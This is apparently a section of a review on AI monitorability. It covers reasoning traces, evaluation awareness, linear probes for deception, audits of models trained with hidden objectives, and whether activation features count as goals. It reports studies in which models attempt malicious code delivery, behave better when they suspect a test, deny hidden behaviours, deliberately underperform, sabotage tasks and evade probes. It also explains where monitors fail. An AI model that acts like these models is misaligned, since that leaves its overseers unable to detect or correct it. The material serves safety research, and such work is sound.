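UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. A trace can help even if it is not completely faithful. If a model writes in its trace about how to disguise malicious code, a monitor can block the code without knowing whether the model's goal is to cause damage or only to finish its task.

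In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2026), Melody Guan and colleagues found that monitors with access to traces detected misbehaviour better than monitors that saw only actions. This supports using traces to detect misbehaviour more than it supports using them to identify goals, because a monitor can detect an act correctly and still be wrong about the reason for it.

The advantage may also shrink. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* quotes OpenAI as reporting "a substantial decrease" in the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's traces compared with earlier models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report, based on AISI's tests, that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

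### When a model suspects a test

A model that wants to do well in a test may behave well during it whatever its other goals are. Suppose a model with good goals always behaves well, while a model with bad goals behaves well in 40% of situations it thinks are real and 95% of those it suspects are tests. Good behaviour then multiplies the odds that the model's goals are good by 1 / 0.40 = 2.5 if it thinks the situation is real, but by only 1 / 0.95, or about 1.05, if it suspects a test.

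This makes it hard to interpret the improvement in newer Anthropic models. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of AISI's scenarios, compared with 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. But the newer models were also much more likely to write that the exercise might be a test of their alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend). Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from recognising the test.

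A trace that does not mention a test is not good evidence that the model didn't suspect one. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of its traces, but when researchers asked afterwards about the purpose of the exercise, it identified the exercise as an alignment test 45% of the time. The model may have suspected a test all along without writing it down, or the question may have prompted the suspicion. Ericsson and Simon had the latter concern about asking people whether they had a particular subgoal.

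A model's suspicion that its situation is fake can also make its bad behaviour harder to interpret. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of scenarios, but in 89% of all its runs it wrote that its tool results were fabricated. If it believed this, its attacks are weaker evidence that it would harm a real person, though they still went beyond its instructions. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence anyway, because Mythos 5 had attacked a real person while calling its targets simulated. This seems right for predicting what a model will do after release, since a model that mistakes real people for simulated ones may harm them whatever its goals are.

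Developers can also look in a model's internal activations for signs that it suspects it is being tested. The forum writer cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic found such signs connected to a specific choice the model made in 43% of its audits of Mythos 5.2. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. As cheema points out, these figures do not show whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. To find out, researchers would have to change the suspicion while keeping the rest of the situation the same.

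## Internal activations of AI models

To change a model's suspicion that it is being tested, or its preference for a phone that earns a commission, researchers first have to find it in the model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. For each token, every layer of a language model passes a list of numbers to the next layer, with 2,880 numbers per list in GPT-OSS-20B. The last layer's list determines what the model is likely to write next. Activations can therefore contain information that never appears in a reasoning trace.

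### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that turns a list of activations, h, into a score:

score = w·h + b

To calculate w·h, the probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. The constant b shifts the score up or down. Researchers collect activations from examples they have labelled, have a program choose the w and b that best separate the two groups, and test the probe on new examples.

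Suppose the shopping assistant had only two activations per token, and researchers wanted to know when it was taking the commission on phone F into account. They label conversations by whether the instructions mention the commission, and training produces w = (2, −1) and b = −1. In a conversation where the instructions mention it, h is (3, 1) and the score is 6 − 1 − 1 = 4. In one where they don't, h is (1, 2) and the score is 2 − 2 − 1 = −1. A threshold of zero separates the two conversations.

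The probe shows that the model's activations contain information about the commission. This is expected, since the input mentioned the commission, and the information may still have no effect on which phone the model recommends. The probe may also have learned to detect something that accompanied the commission in the examples, such as longer instructions.

### Testing whether a model uses the information

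To find out whether the information matters, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes. They can remove the direction w by subtracting the part of h that lies along it:

h − [(w·h) / (w·w)] × w

For h = (3, 1), both w·h and w·w are 5, so researchers subtract (2, −1) and get (1, 2). The activations now match those from the conversation without the commission. Suppose again that the assistant recommends phone F in 60 of 100 conversations that mention the commission and in 20 of 100 that don't. If removing the direction lowers the 60 to about 20, the model was using it. If the number stays at 60, the model may have ignored the information or had another copy of it elsewhere. Researchers can also add (2, −1) in conversations without the commission and see whether recommendations of phone F rise.

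A large enough change could disrupt almost anything a model does, so researchers also remove random directions for comparison and check the model's other abilities. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which Andy Arditi and colleagues found and removed a direction connected with refusing harmful requests. The model stopped refusing, while its scores on general tests stayed close to normal. Detection and control do not always go together, and a probe can use any by-product of a computation, including one that later layers ignore. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports dissociations between detection and control for deception.

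Inferring a goal from activations is a reverse inference, like inferring guilt from a wide pupil, because several internal states could produce the same measurement. But researchers can record all of a model's activations, whereas pupil width is a single number. They can also change one thing inside the model and run it again on the same input. The closest human equivalent in the earlier examples is the study of patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, but researchers couldn't restore the damaged area and have the patients choose again.

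### Probes for deception

In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes to detect deception in Llama 3.3 70B. They told the model to be honest or deceptive while it completed simple facts. They cut off the end of each fact, so the remaining text could still have led to a true or false statement, and trained a probe on the activations. To score a new response, they averaged the probe's scores over its tokens. They reported that the method caught at least 96% of deceptive responses when they set the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary responses.

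Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that the released code set this threshold using the scores of individual tokens, instead of each response's average score as the researchers had described. After Cooney and colleagues corrected this, the share of lies caught in a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

Gupta and colleagues then tested two of the original probes on falsehoods that were not meant to fool anyone. Both probes flagged between 87% and 100% of responses when the model was being sarcastic, playing a game of "wrong answers only" or reciting an actor's line. They did better when the model translated or paraphrased someone else's lie, flagging fewer than 36% of responses. When the model played a medieval peasant with false beliefs, the probe trained on simple facts flagged 4% of responses and the one trained on role-play flagged 96%.

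*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) concludes that probes trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions detect an intent to deceive, but Gupta and colleagues' results suggest that such a probe may instead detect a request to say something false, which is present both in lying and in a game of giving wrong answers. Both papers give reasons to doubt that a single probe can detect every kind of deception.

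Even a probe that ranks cases well can miss many of them at a practical threshold. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe for falsified reports with an AUROC of 0.979, so a randomly chosen positive case would outscore a randomly chosen negative one 97.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the sessions that contained falsification. With one that flagged 1%, it caught 18.9%. At the 2% threshold, an honest session of 20 turns would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm if the errors were independent.

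The activations in this test also came from GLM-4.7-Flash as it read the sessions, not from Gemini, which wrote them. The probe may help detect falsified reports, but it cannot reveal anything about Gemini's goals that was not already in the text.

### Lies about a hidden goal

Researchers would most like to catch models that hide goals they acquired in training. To imitate this, Cooney and colleagues at UK AISI trained 13 models to have hidden behaviours and deny them. For example, some models assumed that the user was a woman, and others deliberately did badly on maths questions asked in English. The team kept only denials whose reasoning traces showed that the model knew about the behaviour. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Guessing scores 0.5.

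| Method | What it reads | Lies told on instruction | Lies about hidden behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method | Activations | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the model's reply to "Did you lie?" | Activations | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using 50 unrelated questions | Output probabilities | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Another AI model as judge | Traces and answers | – | 0.82 |

The judge did best partly because the researchers had selected lies that were visible in the traces. But the probes' decline shows that a method's success at detecting instructed lies is poor evidence that it can detect lies a model was trained to tell.

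In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) had better results with larger probes that combine activations from several layers and many tokens. They trained the probes on 152,980 transcripts, labelled by whether the model's last reply contradicted something it had good reason to believe. Then they asked pairs of models whether they had a particular goal. In each pair, both models denied it, but only one was telling the truth. The researchers removed the reasoning traces, so nobody could have identified the liar from the text.

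Hollinsworth and colleagues tried this with eight models, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. For five of the eight, the probe scored a lie above an honest denial between 90.4% and 99.7% of the time. The figures were 81% and 83% for the two models that made assumptions about the user's gender, and 63% for the one that did badly at maths. They argue that this last model did not really believe it had the goal, since the figure rose to 93% when the conversation included an example of its behaviour. This is plausible, but they needed that extra test, because if every missed lie counted as a sincere belief, no result could show that the probe had failed.

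The eighth model steered business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, but behaved normally with users of a free service. The probe flagged 94% of the model's denials to business customers and only 2% of those to free users. The researchers suggest that the model takes on a different persona with free users, one that does not believe it has the goal. An auditor who questioned the model only as a free user would therefore have missed the goal.

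In these tests, activations provided much information beyond the visible text but little beyond the model's output probabilities. The researchers also asked each model "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". This method had a median accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 90.8% for the probe. The tests cannot show whether a probe can detect lies that a monitor would miss in the traces, because the researchers kept only lies that a monitor had detected there.

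Activations helped more with agents that had secret instructions to sabotage their work. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe on one large model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage than a text monitor did. That monitor had no access to the traces, so this comparison does not show whether activations were better than traces either.

Detecting a false denial reveals a goal only if the model knows it has the goal. Cooney and colleagues think it is probably possible to train a model that has a harmful goal but is not aware enough of that goal to report it honestly.

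### Audits of models with hidden objectives

An auditor usually doesn't know which goal to look for. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit the biases of reward models and to refuse to admit it. Four teams who had not been told this objective tried to discover it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them succeeded. The teams could also learn from what the model wrote, so this result alone does not show how much activations contributed.

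Sheshadri and colleagues made a more direct comparison. They created 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an AI agent investigate each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the model under investigation to continue.

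Tools that used activations were less helpful. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and received the weaker training against confessing. They lowered it by about four percentage points on models with the stronger training against confessing.

One of these tools, a sparse autoencoder, breaks activations down into features that people can often interpret. In tests on a model that was hostile to AI regulation, the agent identified this behaviour in one of 16 runs through conversation alone. It succeeded in eight with the autoencoder, which found features related to AI governance and criticism of government, but in 15 with a tool that used only prompts.

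Activations also produced false leads. Adding a direction meant to make the models more honest often led them to confess falsely to misbehaviour, and the agent's overall success rate fell to 22.3%. The agent also sometimes failed to use relevant evidence. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder found features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic coding questions. The agent was based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable one might have used the same evidence better.

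*AuditBench* suggests that an audit depends heavily on getting a model to reveal its behaviour in words or actions. Similarly, *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that an auditor using prompts found planted biases more often in models that voiced them more readily (correlation 0.79).

### A monitor that failed and a monitor that succeeded

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* uses two case studies to show that researchers can find a step of reasoning in a model's activations without a monitor being able to judge the reasoning, and that a monitor can succeed without anyone having found the mechanism behind the behaviour.

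In the first study, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model analysed 200 pieces of code for security flaws. The researchers trained probes to detect whether its written analysis contained three kinds of step, such as identifying a vulnerability. The probes had AUROCs between 0.84 and 0.98. But they used activations recorded while the model reread its analysis, and classifiers given only the text did about as well. The probes may therefore have detected what the model was reading rather than how it had reached its answer.

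Removing a direction provided better evidence. When the researchers removed the direction for identifying a vulnerability, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for each of five random directions. Of the 27 analyses that had originally identified a vulnerability, 13 no longer did. Two unmodified runs produced identical text in every case, so random variation between runs cannot explain the differences. The evidence is still modest because the p-values, uncorrected for multiple tests, were 0.051 for the verdicts and 0.034 for the missing identifications, and only 36 of the 59 pairs had two readable verdicts.

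The researchers then asked a jury of three GPT models whether each analysis was correct, partly correct or incorrect. The jury saw the code, the trace, the model's answer and a reference answer. It agreed with a human expert on 42% of the 59 cases, whereas always guessing "correct" would have matched the expert on 53%. For two other models' analyses, the jury also did worse than always guessing the most common label. In one case, it accepted a false claim that null characters in a piece of text could cause a memory overflow. They could not, because the function that measures the text and the functions that copy it all stop at the same character.

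These figures probably understate how well the jury would do on ordinary cases, because the researchers deliberately included many that a monitor had got wrong. When they combined "partly correct" and "incorrect", the jury was right 66% of the time, but the improvement over the 53% baseline could be due to chance. The probes detected whether a step was present, while the jury judged whether the analysis was right. The study does support its narrower claim that a monitor can fail even on a faithful trace because the judgement is hard.

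In the second case study, the same model answered 398 multiple-choice questions with and without a statement that a Stanford professor favoured a particular wrong answer. In 48 cases it switched from the right answer to the professor's. A GPT monitor that saw the question, trace, answer and answer key correctly classified all 22 cases in a balanced sample as changed or unchanged. But every changed answer was wrong and every unchanged one was right, so checking the answers against the key would have worked equally well without the trace.

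The researchers tried to find where in the model the professor's influence acted. They copied activations from the run without the hint into the run with it and measured how much of the original preference returned:

R = (m_patched − m_hinted) / (m_clean − m_hinted)

Here m is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the hinted one. If m is 4 without the hint, −2 with it and 1 after the copying, R is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, so copying restored half of the lost preference for the right answer. The researchers ran seven tests of this kind. Only a broad search found places where copying had more effect in changed cases than in unchanged ones, and that difference disappeared in follow-up tests. The influence may be spread across the model, or the methods may have missed it.

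About 73% of the traces in a selected set mentioned the professor, but the researchers could not establish that these mentions reflected how the hint worked. They propose that anyone making a claim about reasoning traces state which links in the argument they have tested and which they assume. By this standard, a university could use the monitor to flag swayed answers in cases like these, but it could not show students the trace as an account of how the model reached its answer.

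### When a feature counts as a goal

Suppose a probe finds a feature that is active whenever the shopping assistant deals with commissions. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, explains why this would not be enough to call the feature a goal. A model can represent a war because it believes one has started, because it is reasoning about what would happen if one did, or because it wants one. Chalmers notes that the philosopher David Lewis posed the same problem about people in 1974, when he asked how we could work out what a man named Karl believes and desires from all the physical facts about him. Armstrong argued that even a full wiring diagram would not show which part to label "preferences".

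Three tests would together make the label "goal" reasonable:

- **The feature persists across situations.** A goal of earning commissions should be present when the assistant sells laptops as well as phones, and when the customer writes in French.
- **Changing the feature changes choices in the way the goal predicts.** Weakening it should make the assistant less likely to recommend whichever product earns a commission, without making it worse at comparing cameras.
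- **The feature explains behaviour in new settings.** If the shop moves the commission from phone F to phone B, an assistant that wants commissions should switch to B. One that has only learned to favour F should not.

The third test helps separate goals from beliefs, because a change in belief should redirect the behaviour while the goal stays the same. Marks and colleagues had behavioural evidence of this kind, since their model also exploited reward-model biases that they had held out for testing. Cooney and colleagues consider this one of the strongest checks of its type.

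*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a case to which all three tests apply. The researchers instructed GPT-OSS-20B to reach a marked square by moving one step at a time through grids of up to 15 by 15 squares. The model's performance did not change significantly when they rotated or reflected the grid, or swapped the start and the destination. A probe could also locate the destination from the model's activations, to within an average of two squares even on the largest grids.

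The probe's map partly explained the model's mistakes. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 57.9% would have been right if the map had been accurate. Some of this agreement could be chance, since there are only four possible moves and more than one may be right. Overall, the model's moves fitted the probe's map slightly less well than they fitted the real grid.

The feature did not clearly pass the second test. The researchers replaced activations with ones from a grid where the destination or the model was in a different place. Replacing activations in a single layer, at the positions where they had read the map, did not affect the model's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced activations in every layer at once, either where the model read the grid or just before it chose a move. Replacing everything the model has computed about a grid is close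 to showing it a different grid, so this intervention does not isolate a goal.

In new settings, the model always fetched the key and reached the destination when a locked door blocked the way. But it also picked up the key in 17% of runs without a door. When two routes were equally short, it picked up a useless key on one of them in 67.3% of runs. Something besides reaching the destination therefore also influenced its path.

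These results are good evidence that the model pursued a goal, but not that the researchers found that goal inside it. The decoded map shows where the model represents the marked square as being, and a model with the goal of avoiding the square would need the same information.

### Who supplies the labels

A probe learns to reproduce assigned labels, and all the methods of assigning them have weaknesses. A model that follows an instruction to lie may be role-playing. A model trained to say that the sky is green may be lying, may have come to believe it, or may have learned to say it by reflex. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of publicly available models with hidden behaviours and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.

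The researchers checked their own models with tasks that involved the hidden belief without mentioning it. For example, they asked a model to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb can reveal the speaker's gender. The two versions of their model used the gender they were trained to assume in 60% and 78% of such tasks on average. An earlier model, trained to assume that the user was female, still treated the user as male 23% of the time.

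Asking a model directly about its goals is not a reliable substitute for examining its activations. When Cooney and colleagues put 22 yes-or-no questions about goals and training to the ordinary version of Llama 3.3 70B, it falsely confessed on four, including one about having a hidden objective.

Other AI models often supply the labels instead. To test probes on false answers about Chinese politics, Hollinsworth and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 decide which answers were deceptive. They avoided models developed in China because those might have accepted the same falsehoods. That choice seems sensible, but any bias in Claude's judgments would affect the measured accuracy of the probes. The researchers estimated that 0.74% of their training labels were wrong, using another Claude model as the standard.

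Cooney and colleagues point out a circularity in all such tests. To label a statement as a lie, researchers must already have another way to detect what the model believes, so the tests leave out any lie that nobody can yet detect. They suggest a contest in which one team trains models to deceive the detectors and another tries to catch the deception. The models in their own experiments were not trained to deceive the detectors.
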